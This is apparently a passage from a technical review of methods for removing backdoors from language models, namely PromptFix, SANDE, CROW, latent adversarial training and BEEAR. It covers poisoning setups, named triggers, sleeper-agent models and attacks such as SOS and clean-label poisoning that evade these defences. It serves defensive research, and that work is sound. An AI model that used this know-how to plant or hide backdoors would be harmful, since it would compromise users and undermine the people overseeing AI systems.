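The symbol $\oplus$ means joining sequences of tokens, and $w$ is the weight given to classifying clean text correctly. The two searches alternate, so each search for trigger tokens can find triggers that still work against the latest fixing prompt. In practice, the outer step trains $p$ to produce the right class when $t$ is present. Another term keeps the model's internal summary of clean text close to what it was before.

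PromptFix never changes the model's weights. The defender puts the fixing prompt in front of every input, and without it the backdoor returns. PromptFix therefore shows how well an adversary working on the input embeddings can find a backdoor, but not whether training against that adversary would remove it from the weights.

PromptFix has no bound $\epsilon$. Each soft trigger token is a weighted average of the vocabulary's embeddings, with positive weights that add up to 1. If nearly all the weight falls on one word, the soft token is nearly that word, so ten soft tokens can come arbitrarily close to any ten-token trigger in the same position. However, the search starts from an equal mixture of all words and may settle on a mixture that doesn't correspond to any of them.

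PromptFix always puts its soft trigger tokens in front of the text, but Zhang and colleagues argue that the defender does not need to know the real trigger's position. The models they use add a position vector to each embedding, so a soft token could imitate a word at another position by including the difference between the two position vectors. This works if the soft token can be any vector, but may fail if it must be an average of word embeddings. The argument also does not carry over directly to Llama models, which handle position inside the attention blocks. The defender does need to know the attacker's target class, which PromptFix finds by trying each class and choosing the one with the strongest and steadiest signs of a backdoor.

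The main test used 100 backdoored sentiment classifiers built on DistilBERT, a small language model. With four training examples, PromptFix lowered the average ASR from 91% to 11%, but accuracy on clean reviews fell from 88% to 75%. DBS, an earlier method that searches for a trigger once and then fine-tunes the model against it, reached about the same ASR with 71% accuracy. The triggers DBS finds are only remotely similar to the real ones, so a substitute trigger can be useful without being a close match.

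Treatment worked better with more soft tokens. On ten models whose triggers had at least six tokens, the attack success rate after treatment was 70% with one soft token, 55% with two, 40% with five and 14% with ten. Zhang and colleagues had tuned the other settings for ten tokens, which may exaggerate the trend.

Against other attacks on a BERT classifier, PromptFix lowered the ASR from 100% to 13% for a backdoor that the attacker had confined to the trigger's own embeddings, and from almost 100% to 22% for one spread across the layers. When the trigger was a type of sentence structure, the ASR fell only from 91% to 56%. PromptFix's tokens go in front of a sentence and do not change its structure, so they would have to imitate that trigger's effect in some other way.

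PromptFix did worst against an attack called SOS, where the ASR was still 72% after the defence. The SOS attacker uses several trigger words and trains the model to behave normally when only some of them are present. Zhang and colleagues think this stops PromptFix from finding and removing the backdoor piece by piece. An attacker who expects a defence at the embeddings can therefore deliberately create the toy model's threshold problem.

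### Imitating a trigger from its known output

PromptFix needs a short list of classes, so Zhang and colleagues do not apply it to models that write text. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) present SANDE, a method for such models, in *Simulate and Eliminate*. SANDE requires the defender to know at least the beginning of the bad output. They argue that a defender is more likely to notice a strange answer than to work out which words caused it.

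SANDE has two stages. The first keeps the weights $\theta$ fixed and learns a series of soft tokens $p$, called a parrot prompt, that makes the model produce the bad response $r$ on clean prompts. The second fixes the parrot prompt and trains the model to give the good answer $y_i$ in spite of it:

$$p^{*} = \arg\min_{p} \sum_i -\log P_\theta(r \mid p\oplus x_i), \qquad \min_{\theta} \sum_i -\log P_\theta(y_i \mid p^{*}\oplus x_i).$$

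SANDE's parrot prompt is a targeted universal perturbation with no limit on its length. Unlike LAT, SANDE searches for it only once, so it does not check whether a different one would work on the repaired model.

Li and colleagues planted a backdoor in Llama-2-7B and Qwen1.5-4B that makes them begin their answers with "You are stupid" when the prompt contains "Current year 2023". They made two versions of each model with different datasets, and all four had an attack success rate of almost 100%. Fine-tuning on 10,000 clean examples from the same dataset left the rate at about 95% or higher. SANDE reduced it to 0.34% or less, and to 0.13% or less when the defender knew only the first token of the insult.

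Surprisingly, moving the parrot prompt to other positions made no difference to removal, although position mattered a great deal when Zeng and colleagues trained models against a universal string. SANDE may depend less on position because its target is a fixed phrase. Training a model not to say "You are stupid" while the parrot prompt pushes it strongly towards those words could suppress the phrase without changing the parts of the model that detect the trigger. Li and colleagues also applied SANDE to models whose trigger produces one of several insults, and the ASR fell to 0%. This would suggest that SANDE had disabled more than a phrase if the parrot prompt was trained on only one insult, but they don't say whether it was.

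Li and colleagues conclude that parrot prompts are less effective than the real trigger, which suggests that the prompts copy it imperfectly. When they used the real trigger in the second stage, scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, changed by less than a point. With the parrot prompt, scores fell by 0.2 to 2.8 points, and by 2.1 to 4.5 points when the defender knew only the first token.

SANDE would be difficult to use on a backdoor that inserts vulnerabilities into code, because the bad answers don't all start the same way. It doesn't always work on other backdoors either. *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (2026) reports that an older backdoor still had an attack success rate (ASR) of 89% after SANDE was applied.

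### Where the perturbation enters and where the loss acts

CROW needs no knowledge of the bad output or the trigger's position. Min, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *CROW*, begin from the observation that hidden states usually change smoothly from one layer to the next, while a trigger causes abrupt changes in a backdoored model. They measure abruptness with the angle between successive hidden states, averaged over the $T$ tokens and $N$ layers:

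$$L_{\text{cons}} = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{l=2}^{N}\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(1-\cos\big(h^{l}_{t},\,h^{l-1}_{t}\big)\Big).$$

The adversary takes one step at the input embeddings in the direction that increases this loss, and the model then trains on two terms:

$$\delta = \epsilon\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_{h^0}L_{\text{cons}}\big), \qquad \min_\theta\; \mathcal{L}(x) + \alpha\, L_{\text{cons}}(h^0+\delta).$$

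The first term is the ordinary language-modelling loss on clean text. The second, weighted by $\alpha$, penalises abrupt changes under the perturbation. Unlike LAT, CROW does not train the model to give the right answer while perturbed.

Min and colleagues recommend $\epsilon = 0.1$, which limits the change to each embedding entry rather than the L2 length of the whole perturbation. Changing all 4,096 entries of one Llama-2-7B embedding by 0.1 gives a perturbation of L2 length $0.1\sqrt{4096} = 6.4$. Across 50 tokens, the length is 45. This value of $\epsilon$ therefore cannot be compared directly with the bounds in LAT experiments.

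CROW shows that the choice of where to apply the loss matters as well as the choice of which layer to perturb. If a perturbation enters at layer $l$, it affects only the layers after $l$, and a loss on the hidden state at layer $m$ sends error signals only to layers up to $m$. Only layers $l+1$ to $m$ can therefore learn directly from how they process the perturbation. LAT lets the defender choose $l$ and applies the loss to the output, while CROW sets $l$ to 0 and applies the loss throughout the network. In CROW, a detector in layer 5 that causes an abrupt change gets an error signal at that layer, which doesn't have to travel back from the output. This should help with vanishing gradients when the model's weights are updated, although the adversary still needs a useful gradient at the embeddings.

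Min and colleagues ran two ablations on Llama-2-7B that partly separate these choices. One keeps the loss across the layers but removes the perturbation. The other keeps the perturbation but replaces the loss with a penalty on the difference between the clean and perturbed embeddings. In the "one word" attack the trigger is "BadMagic", while the "three phrases" attack needs three triggers in the same prompt. The backdoor either adds insults or makes the model refuse harmless requests. The figures are ASRs:

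| Training | One word, insults | One word, refusal | Three phrases, insults | Three phrases, refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.0% | 94.5% | 63.3% | 82.2% |
| Clean fine-tuning | 21.7% | 98.5% | 26.1% | 46.4% |
| Loss across layers, no perturbation | 1.6% | 49.0% | 3.2% | 18.8% |
| Perturbation, loss at embeddings only | 2.6% | 98.0% | 9.3% | 30.2% |
| CROW | 0.5% | 19.6% | 2.1% | 2.4% |

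The loss across layers produces most of the reduction in attack success rate (ASR) on the insult backdoors without any adversarial perturbation. The perturbation matters more for the refusal backdoors, where it lowers the ASR from 49% to 20% in one case and from 19% to 2% in the other.

In the embedding-only row, $l$ and $m$ are both 0, so there are no layers in between and the penalty cannot train the detectors. The result should be about the same as clean fine-tuning, and for the one-word refusal backdoor the figures are nearly identical. It is unclear why the other three are lower. This ablation shows that the loss should not stop at the embeddings, but it does not show that the perturbation should start there. Testing that would have required keeping the loss fixed and moving the perturbation to, say, layer 4 or layer 9.

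CROW's theoretical argument for starting at the embeddings is that small changes there can grow. If each of 32 layers lengthened a change by 10%, it would end up 21 times as long. The consistency loss is meant to prevent this by making each layer change its input very little. But a layer can add almost nothing to the hidden states it sees in training and still react strongly to others. For example, a smoothness penalty would not change the toy model's detectors, because small perturbations do not activate them. CROW's adversary can always find a perturbation that makes the hidden states less smooth, but it may be unrelated to the backdoor.

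In the original experiments, CROW used 100 clean examples and took less than four minutes per model. In CodeLlama-7B, it reduced the ASR from 63% to 0.9% for a backdoor that inserts a line into Python code. Several of the ASRs after CROW were above 5%, the highest being 25% for the three-phrase refusal backdoor in Llama-2-13B, although Min and colleagues write that CROW consistently brings the ASR below 5%. They report that a slightly higher $\alpha$ reduces the 19.6% ASR in the table to less than 3%.

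CROW reduces helpfulness. Llama-2-7B models with insult backdoors averaged 3.8 out of 10 after CROW and 5.3 after clean fine-tuning on the same 100 examples. In *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), Llama-2-13B's MMLU score fell from 0.52 to between 0.35 and 0.47 after CROW.

### Conflicting results on newer models

Two tests of CROW from 2026 disagree sharply. In one, *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (Min, Pham and Sun, 2026), three of CROW's four authors used it as a baseline for a new detection method. They report that CROW left an attack success rate of 16% on Llama-3-8B, 74% on Qwen2.5-7B and almost 100% on Gemma-2-9B. Clean fine-tuning did nearly as well on the Llama model, at 19%. Both treatments also made 11–24% of outputs incoherent.

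In *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?*, Zeng, Niu and colleagues (2026) found that CROW worked on all three model families, but only against dirty-label attacks, in which the attacker adds the trigger to training examples and changes their labels to the one they want. CROW reduced the average ASR of these backdoors to 16% on Llama-3.1-8B, 10% on Qwen2.5-7B and 13% on Gemma-2-9B. It hardly helped against clean-label attacks, in which the attacker adds the trigger only to examples that already have the desired label. The average ASRs of those backdoors were still 85–91% after CROW.

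The tasks may explain some of the disagreement over Gemma and Qwen. Min, Pham and Sun tested negative-sentiment and refusal backdoors in written answers, while two of the three datasets in the other study involve choosing a label. The other study's figures may also be unreliable, because its ASRs before treatment are the same to the decimal place for all three models in all 18 combinations of dataset and attack. That is very unlikely if each model was measured separately.

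Zeng, Niu and colleagues attribute the difference between the two kinds of attack to the features each backdoor uses. One comparison on Gemma examined the 60 features that contributed most to a backdoor. For a dirty-label attack, 35 of them became active mainly when the trigger was in the poisoned model's input. For the matching clean-label attack, only 10 did, and more of the others were also active on ordinary text. A backdoor that strengthens features already in use may not cause the abrupt change that CROW penalises.

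The depth of the perturbation may matter too. Min, Pham and Sun looked for the layer where the change in the last token's hidden state best distinguished triggered from clean prompts. That layer was most often in the middle third of the network in Llama-3-8B, but in the last third for 11 of 14 backdoors in Gemma and 9 of 14 in Qwen2.5-7B. CROW's loss acts on the late layers, but a perturbation at the embeddings must pass through many layers before it can cause a change there. This would fit the poor results on Gemma and Qwen in the same study. Applying CROW's loss to these models with the perturbation at several depths would test this directly.

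### Planting a substitute trigger

A soft token may not match any real word, and the search for one may fail. Two studies from 2026 avoid both problems by using a real trigger planted by the defender. In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026), the defender teaches the model to respond badly to the word "BadMagic" and then trains it to ignore that word. In one test on a Qwen2.5 model, this lowered the attack success rate of a different, unknown trigger from 77% to 0%. The training prompts are ordinary text, so every layer processes hidden states that could occur in real use, and no adversarial search is needed.

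The method depends on the two backdoors sharing enough of their internal mechanism. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) planted eight backdoors in the same model and then trained it to ignore one trigger at a time. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing a trigger for German or for a change of letter case also suppressed the trigger for French, while training on clean text did not. But triggers for the fixed sentences "MY NAME IS BOB" and "MY NAME IS ALICE" kept an average ASR near 100% when they removed other kinds of backdoor.

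Removing one backdoor did the most to remove another when both removals changed the model's activations in similar ways. A defender who doesn't know the trigger cannot make this comparison, so they would have to guess what kind of behaviour the attacker planted or try several substitutes.

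## Perturbing an early layer: untargeted latent adversarial training

PromptFix, SANDE and CROW all perturb the input embeddings, and none of their experiments shows whether perturbing a few layers deeper would work better. Casper and colleagues made that comparison in 2024. They planted backdoors in an image classifier, a text classifier and a chatbot, then tried to remove them either with untargeted LAT at one hidden layer or with a similar adversary at the input. They called the backdoors "trojans", a common synonym.

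### Where the idea came from

Casper and colleagues credit three earlier posts, by Paul Christiano (2019), Hubinger (2019) and Jermyn (2022). Hubinger built a training penalty around Christiano's pseudo-inputs, which are descriptions of situations where a model would misbehave. Jermyn replaced the descriptions with direct changes to the model's activations and named the technique latent adversarial training.

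In 2018, Sankaranarayanan and others had already used much the same technique on image classifiers, perturbing hidden layers to make the classifiers resist small changes to pixels. According to Casper and colleagues, this took little computation and did limited harm to accuracy on ordinary images.

Jermyn did not expect LAT to repair a model that was already robustly deceptive, and thought it would have to find the switch between good and bad behaviour early in training, before the model developed a more obscure structure. Casper and colleagues start LAT only once the backdoor is fully in place, as a defender who has downloaded a model would have to. But their backdoors are memorised responses with no mechanism for concealing them, so removing them would not show that LAT can repair a robustly deceptive model.

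### Three treatments for the same backdoors

In each experiment, Casper and colleagues first fine-tuned a model on poisoned data to plant eight backdoors, then fine-tuned it on clean data under one of three treatments. In LAT, the adversary perturbed a hidden layer. In ordinary adversarial training, it perturbed the pixels of an input image or the embeddings of an input text. The third treatment added random vectors of the same length as LAT's perturbations to the hidden layer, to check whether the adversary's search achieved more than noise would.

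The treatments did not include clean fine-tuning without perturbation, which would have been a useful baseline because clean fine-tuning alone considerably weakened the insult backdoors in the CROW experiments.

They ran each treatment with several values of $\epsilon$ and saved versions of the model, called checkpoints, at several points during training. They scored each checkpoint on ordinary performance and on resistance to the backdoors. The Pareto frontier consists of the checkpoints that no other checkpoint beats on both scores, and a larger area under it means better combinations of the two scores are available.

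Comparing frontiers makes sense because the same $\epsilon$ can be a large perturbation at one layer and a small one at another. However, finding the best checkpoints requires testing the model on the triggers. Defenders who don't know the triggers can measure only ordinary performance, so they may choose a checkpoint far below the frontier.

The table compares LAT with adversarial training at the input on backdoor removal:

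| Model | Layer perturbed in LAT | Planted backdoors | Better frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | After the last residual block | Four image patches | LAT, with a 68% larger gain in area |
| ResNet-50 | After the last residual block | Four natural image features | LAT, with a 1.5% larger gain |
| DeBERTa-v3-large | 3 of 24 | Eight mislabelled sentences | LAT, with a 1.0% larger gain |
| Llama-2-7B-chat, Anthropic-HH data | 4 of 32 | Eight keywords | LAT |
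| Llama-2-7B-chat, BeaverTails data | 4 of 32 | The same eight keywords | Input embeddings |

The percentages are relative. LAT's gain would be 68% larger than adversarial training's if the two methods enlarged the area by 0.168 and 0.10, or by 0.0168 and 0.010. A defender cannot determine from these percentages how often a trigger still works after treatment.

### Images: a late layer and a large gain

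The image model, ResNet-50, learned to give a randomly chosen wrong label when an image contained either a 64-by-64-pixel patch or a particular natural feature. LAT perturbed a layer that is followed only by an averaging step and a linear classifier. Although this is about as late as a perturbation can go, every checkpoint on the frontiers came from LAT.

The patch result suggests that late perturbations can be useful in a classifier, despite Jermyn's advice to keep the adversary out of the last few layers. Perhaps training moves ordinary images further from the boundaries between classes, so the patch no longer pushes them across. The toy model with two detectors allowed a similar repair after its last layer, which was to raise the score needed for a harmful answer.

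For the natural-feature triggers, LAT probably had less opportunity to improve on adversarial training. These features already occur in some correctly labeled ImageNet pictures in the clean data, so fine-tuning on that data would train against the triggers directly, regardless of the perturbation.

LAT also did better than adversarial training on pixels against 18 kinds of image attack that neither treatment used in training, again with a 68% larger gain in area. Most checkpoints from the pixel training were more vulnerable to these attacks than the model was before it.

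### Text classification: eight memorised mistakes

DeBERTa's task was to decide whether a passage described someone being injured. Casper and colleagues planted each backdoor by putting 250 copies of one mislabelled sentence into the training data. For example, a sentence about a robot doctor healing a patient was labelled as describing an injury. An attacker could not attach such a backdoor to another passage, so removing it is more like correcting a memorised mistake than disabling an ordinary trigger.

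The 1.0% advantage is also small for such a coarse test. The researchers scored the classifier by ROC-AUC. If each injurious passage is paired with each harmless one, this is the share of pairs in which the classifier ranks the injurious passage higher. Four of the planted sentences describe harm and four do not, which gives 16 pairs. If the backdoor score used only these sentences, correcting the order of one pair would raise it by about 6 percentage points.

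LAT was also ahead on only part of the frontier, mainly where checkpoints balanced ordinary performance and resistance most evenly. Being untargeted did not disadvantage the adversary in this experiment, because with only two labels, pushing the classifier away from the right label also pushes it toward the planted one.

### Text generation: the same backdoors, opposite results

The Llama experiments are the most relevant to language-model backdoors. Casper and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat on 10,000 desirable and 10,000 undesirable examples, of which they had poisoned 200. The triggers were the NATO alphabet words "alpha" to "hotel", each followed by its own fixed string of nonsense. The second stage used 10,000 desirable examples.

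They did this once with Anthropic-HH, a dataset of preferred and rejected chatbot answers, and once with BeaverTails, whose answers are labeled for harmfulness. With Anthropic-HH, perturbing layer 4 removed the backdoors better than perturbing the embeddings. With BeaverTails, perturbing the embeddings worked better. This was the only experiment in which adversarial training broadly beat LAT. The researchers do not explain the reversal. Both experiments used the same backdoors, base model and layers, so a general advantage for either layer cannot explain both results.

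One-word triggers should be fairly easy to imitate by perturbing the embeddings. If the bound allowed, the adversary could turn one word's vector into the vector for "alpha". To imitate Gaperon's French trigger, it would have to change nine tokens in the right combination.

But an untargeted adversary is under little pressure to find that vector, since any wrong answer meets its objective. Some of its perturbations may break the model, and early layers can be fragile. *Latent Adversarial Training (LAT) Improves the Representation of Refusal*, a LessWrong post about how LAT affects a model's refusal of harmful requests, reports that steering at layers 2 and 3 made every response invalid. Casper and colleagues left targeted adversaries to future work, and Sheshadri and colleagues studied them later in 2024.

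The backdoor scores are changes in loss, not attack success rates. A higher loss means the model gives the planted string a lower probability, but the model may still write it. Suppose treatment raises the loss from 0.05 to 0.5 for every token in a 20-token string. The probability of the whole string falls from 37% to 0.005%, so a model that samples from its predicted probabilities would rarely write it. But each token still has a probability of 61%, so a model that always chooses the most likely next token will write the entire string. The frontiers can therefore show which treatment weakened the memorised strings more, but not whether either stopped the model from producing them.

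### When training strengthens the backdoor

In some Llama runs, the loss on the planted strings fell during clean fine-tuning, meaning the model became more likely to produce them even though the training data no longer contained the backdoors. Casper and colleagues call this entrenchment. It happened with both datasets and under all three treatments, but only for certain settings and stopping times.

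They compare it to the Sleeper Agents result, in which adversarial training also strengthened a backdoor. The causes may differ, because that training relied on a search for prompts that drew out the bad behaviour. Perturbing with random vectors involves no search but also entrenched the backdoors, so the effect does not require an adversary's search.

The clean data could be responsible. Casper and colleagues had hidden the keywords in desirable examples, and the second stage trained the model only on desirable examples. This may have moved the model back toward the kind of text in which it had learned the strings. Hiding the keywords in undesirable examples would test this explanation, and a run without perturbations would show whether the perturbations contribute.

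Entrenchment is a serious problem for a defender because it may not show up in the training loss. Ordinary performance can improve while the backdoor gets stronger, and a defender who doesn't know the trigger cannot tell which checkpoint to keep.

### How the layer was chosen

Casper and colleagues chose layers by trying several and looking for high scores on both ordinary and adversarial inputs. In transformers, they settled on relatively early layers, such as layer 3 of 24 in DeBERTa and layer 4 of 32 in Llama, which are both 12.5% of the way through the model. They also tried perturbing the queries, keys and values inside Llama's attention blocks, but perturbing the residual stream consistently gave better results.

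The paper compares hidden layers only once, in an appendix on DeBERTa. The researchers set the bound to a fixed proportion of the activations' norm, so that no layer received a disproportionately large perturbation, and averaged three training runs. Most early layers did fairly well, and layer 3 did best. But these scores are for ordinary passages and passages that people wrote to fool the classifier, and the paper has no per-layer results for backdoors in any of the three models.

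Comparing LAT with embedding training therefore compares two depths, and the hidden layer had an advantage because the researchers could pick the best of many hidden layers, while there is only one layer of input embeddings. The appendix uses the same task and the same kinds of score as the main DeBERTa experiment, where LAT's gain against human-written attacks was 1.1% larger than embedding training's. Some of a difference that small could come from picking a layer that scored well by chance. This objection applies less to the result for the planted sentences if the researchers ignored those sentences when they chose the layer.

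A defender could run the same kind of sweep without knowing a trigger, since it needs only clean data and known attacks, but the BeaverTails experiment is a reason not to rely on it. In that experiment, perturbing layer 4 was better than perturbing the embeddings at making Llama forget harmful text, but worse at removing the backdoors. A defender who chose between the two by testing for harmful text would have picked the one that was worse at removing backdoors.

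It is also unclear whether the model has already detected these backdoors' triggers by layer 4. In Gaperon's 8B model, the French trigger's signal is still forming around that depth. A single keyword might need less processing, so a perturbation after layer 4 would come after detection. Casper and colleagues did not trace the keywords through the model, so we cannot tell from their results whether a perturbation activates a detector or imitates its output.

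They found LAT less predictable and harder to configure than adversarial training, and they list its sensitivity to the choice of layer as a limitation. For encoder models, which include DeBERTa, *Explaining the role of Intrinsic Dimensionality in Adversarial Training* (2024) proposes perturbing the layer with the lowest intrinsic dimensionality, roughly the one whose activations vary in the fewest independent ways. Because the adversary's gradients then pass through fewer layers, training takes 25–33% less computing time.

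This saving suggests a layer well beyond the third, since starting at layer 3 of 24 would shorten the gradients' path by only 12.5%. The rule may therefore conflict with the DeBERTa sweep, even though both are meant to make text classifiers robust. The paper tests its method on sentiment classification, safety filtering and text generation, among other tasks, but a layer that works well for those could still be a poor choice for removing a backdoor.

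## Perturbing one middle layer: BEEAR

In BEEAR (Backdoor Embedding Entrapment and Adversarial Removal), by Zeng and colleagues, the adversary perturbs layer 9, using one perturbation for all prompts to push the model toward a chosen bad answer. Casper and colleagues instead perturbed layer 4 of Llama-2-7B, computed a separate perturbation for each prompt and did not target a particular bad answer.

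### A similar shift on every prompt

The method began with an observation about six backdoored models. Four were versions of Llama-2-7B-chat fine-tuned on poisoned data, one was the first contest model, and one was a Mistral-7B copy of the sleeper agent that writes insecure code. Zeng and colleagues recorded each model's hidden states after layer 9, with and without the trigger, and plotted them using principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which the points vary most. In every model, adding the trigger seemed to move the states of different prompts in roughly the same direction.

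If the shift is that uniform, one vector added to a clean hidden state can substitute for the trigger, regardless of the trigger's wording or position in the prompt. The defender can then search for the vector instead of the trigger.

### The search and the repair

Let $x_i$ be a harmful request, $y_i$ a refusal and $\tilde{y}$ the bad answer, which for most of the models is just the word "Sure". The inner step looks for

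$$\delta^{*} = \arg\min_{\delta}\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[\mathcal{L}\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i)+\delta),\, \tilde{y}\big) \;-\; \mathcal{L}\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i)+\delta),\, y_i\big)\Big].$$

The loss is the negative logarithm of a probability, so the bracket equals $\log\big(P(y_i)/P(\tilde{y})\big)$, the log odds of a refusal against "Sure". If a refusal has probability 0.5 and "Sure" has 0.01, the bracket is 3.9. A perturbation that swaps the two probabilities changes it to −3.9.

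The perturbation consists of five vectors, one for each of the last five positions in the prompt, and is the same for every prompt. In Llama-2-7B, it contains 5 × 4,096 = 20,480 numbers. Zeng and colleagues chose the last positions because a model's next token depends most on them. When they varied the number of positions, any number from five to nine worked on all eight models they treated.

BEEAR has no bound $\epsilon$. The search starts from zero and takes $K$ steps of gradient descent with step size $\eta$, so the perturbation can grow only as long as its steps allow:

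$$\lVert\delta_K\rVert \;\le\; \eta\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\lVert\nabla_k\rVert,$$

where $\nabla_k$ is the gradient at step $k$. In practice Zeng and colleagues make $K$ large enough for the search to settle. The requirement that one perturbation work on every prompt does some of the job of a bound, because the adversary cannot exploit the peculiarities of a single request. It also limits coverage to whatever part of the trigger's shift the prompts have in common, and only at the last five positions.

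The outer step keeps $\delta^{*}$ in place and updates the weights:

$$\min_\theta\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathcal{L}\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i)+\delta^{*}),\, y_i\big) \;+\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\mathcal{L}\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x'_j)),\, y'_j\big).$$

The first term trains the model to refuse despite the perturbation. The second uses ordinary prompts $x'_j$ with good answers $y'_j$ and no perturbation, to keep the model useful. After a number of updates, the adversary starts again from zero and searches for a perturbation that works on the new weights.

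For the chatbots, the harmful requests were the first 400 in AdvBench, a standard collection, and the refusals were the backdoored model's own answers to them without the trigger. Another 300 prompts came from real conversations with chatbots. Without such ordinary prompts, the model's helpfulness collapsed, but about 50 were enough to prevent this. Training stopped when the model's score on MT-Bench, a test of helpfulness in conversation, levelled off. A defender can apply this rule without knowing the trigger.

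For the coding model, Zeng and colleagues needed a different bad answer, since insecure code does not begin with "Sure". They used 1,000 samples of insecure code from a held-out part of the attacker's dataset. A real defender would have to write or generate such samples and might choose other kinds of vulnerability.

### Results on eight models

Zeng and colleagues applied BEEAR to eight backdoored models, each with 32 layers. For the chatbots, the ASR below is the share of 120 new AdvBench requests that the model answered without using any phrase from a list of typical refusals. For the coding model, it is the number of tasks on which a code analyser found a vulnerability.

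| Model | Trigger | ASR before | ASR after | MT-Bench after (change) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat, fine-tuned | 12 tokens at the end | 90.8% | 5.0% | 5.18 (+0.49) |
| Llama-2-7B-chat, fine-tuned | 2 tokens at the end | 88.3% | 9.2% | 5.11 (+0.22) |
| Llama-2-7B-chat, fine-tuned | 12 tokens at the start | 90.0% | 8.3% | 4.95 (+0.28) |
| Llama-2-7B-chat, fine-tuned | 2 tokens at the start | 85.0% | 7.5% | 4.23 (+0.61) |
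| Llama-2-7B-chat, fine-tuned | 60 tokens, at both ends | 82.5% | 0% | 5.65 (+0.01) |
| Contest model 1 | `CalatheaOrnata` | 99.2% | 0.8% | 4.10 (+1.14) |
| Contest model 5 | `GlobalWarmingIsReal!` | 95.0% | 2.5% | 4.17 (+0.25) |
| Mistral-7B sleeper agent | The year 2024 | 8 of 17 | 0 of 17 | 4.40 (+0.07) |

On contest model 1, BEEAR left one harmful answer out of 120. The clean reward model's scores also indicate that the backdoor stopped working. The average score on triggered prompts rose from −12.83 to 2.71, almost the same as the 2.79 on prompts without the trigger.

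The sleeper-agent result is less certain because it rests on only 17 tasks. A model that wrote vulnerable code 16% of the time would have about a 5% chance of writing none in all 17. The backdoor was also fairly weak to begin with, since more than half of the triggered answers were safe.

The gains in helpfulness reflect the damage done by poisoning more than any merit of BEEAR. After poisoning, the model with the two-token trigger at the start scored 3.62 on MT-Bench, while the original Llama-2-7B-chat scores 6.37. Training on ordinary conversations probably repaired some of that damage.

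Counting refusal phrases can underestimate the ASR. The list includes common words such as "never" and "is not", so a harmful answer that contains one counts as a refusal. In one of the comparison runs described below, the ASR was 42% by phrase count, but GPT-4 gave 55% of the answers its worst rating for harmfulness. For the seven chatbots after BEEAR, the ASR was between 0% and 7.5% when judged by GPT-4, so the main results do not depend on the phrase list.

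### The layer sweep

To see how much the choice of layer matters, Zeng and colleagues ran BEEAR on all eight models, perturbing each layer from 1 to 31 separately, for a total of 248 combinations of model and layer. Each run lasted up to 15 epochs, or rounds of search and repair. Its score was the first epoch at which the ASR fell below 25%, and a run that never reached that level counted as a failure.

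The layers that worked fastest varied by model, but layers 9 to 12 did well most consistently. In a 32-layer model, these are 28–38% of the way through, much deeper than Casper and colleagues' layer 4.

The range fits the idea that a defender should perturb the model after it detects the trigger and before it computes its answer. In Gaperon's 8B model, for example, the French trigger's signal is complete by about layer 8.

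The sweep may instead have picked out layers 9 to 12 because refusal is easiest to switch off there. On seven of the eight models, the adversary's aim was to turn a refusal into "Sure", so perturbing those layers could defeat the backdoor by making refusal more robust in general. The coding model is the best check on this, because its backdoor doesn't involve refusal, but it is only one model.

The score also measures how quickly the ASR falls, not how well the backdoor is finally removed. Suppose perturbing one layer brings the ASR down to 20% in two epochs and leaves it there, while perturbing another takes six epochs but ends at 1%. The sweep ranks the first layer higher, although most defenders would prefer the second. The 25% threshold is also loose, because a model at that ASR still complies with 30 of 120 harmful requests. The score does not record whether the ASR later rises again.

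Some failures may be due more to the settings than to the layer. Hidden states usually have larger norms in later layers, so if the step size is the same everywhere, the adversary needs more steps in those layers to make an equally large relative change. Zeng and colleagues say that a failed run might succeed with more than 15 epochs. The score also doesn't include helpfulness, so a layer would score very well if training at that layer made the model refuse everything.

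### Tuning a layer with the trigger in hand

A defender who has just downloaded a suspicious model cannot repeat this sweep, because measuring the attack success rate requires prompts that contain the trigger. Someone who had the trigger could directly train the model to ignore it and would not need BEEAR.

Zeng and colleagues swept the layers and tested the number of perturbed positions on the same eight models that they used for their main results. The main results therefore show how well BEEAR works with a layer already known to suit the model. Tests on new models are needed to show how well it works with a layer picked in advance.

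Layers 9 to 12 did well against triggers of different lengths and positions, which gives some reason to expect them to work elsewhere. But seven of the eight models are versions of Llama-2-7B, and the eighth also has 32 layers, so the sweep cannot show whether the useful range is a fixed number of layers from the input or a fixed share of the depth. In an 80-layer model, the useful layers would be 9 to 12 under the first rule and about 23 to 30 under the second.

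A defender could plant a backdoor in a copy of the model and run the sweep on that copy. The result would be useful only if the unknown backdoor formed at a similar depth to the planted one. It may not, since backdoors can differ in how they respond to training. In experiments by Bouger and colleagues, removing other kinds of backdoor had almost no effect on those that produced a fixed sentence.

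One could also compare how easily the inner search succeeds at each layer, which requires no trigger. This would find the layers where a perturbation most easily makes the model output "Sure". However, the Gaperon steering experiments showed that a vector can elicit the planted behaviour without resembling the trigger's own signal.

### Comparison with a search over tokens

Zeng and colleagues compared BEEAR with the token search described earlier, which trains the model against a universal string at the end of the prompt. The search relies on greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which uses gradients to shortlist replacements for each token and then tests them. The ASRs given earlier came from GPT-4's ratings, but those in the table come from the phrase count. The table also gives BEEAR's results on the same two models, with the running time on a server with eight H100 GPUs.

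| Position of the real trigger | Before | 3-token search | 12-token search | BEEAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of the prompt | 91% | 42% (11.4 hours) | 7% (22.7 hours) | 5% (0.1 hours) |
| Start of the prompt | 90% | 88% (10.1 hours) | 79% (20.8 hours) | 8% (0.1 hours) |

When the string has the same length and position as the real trigger, the token search does about as well as BEEAR but takes over 200 times as long. The search hardly helps when the trigger is at the start of the prompt. BEEAR also perturbs only the end of the prompt, yet it removes both backdoors, probably because attention has carried the trigger's effect there by layer 9.

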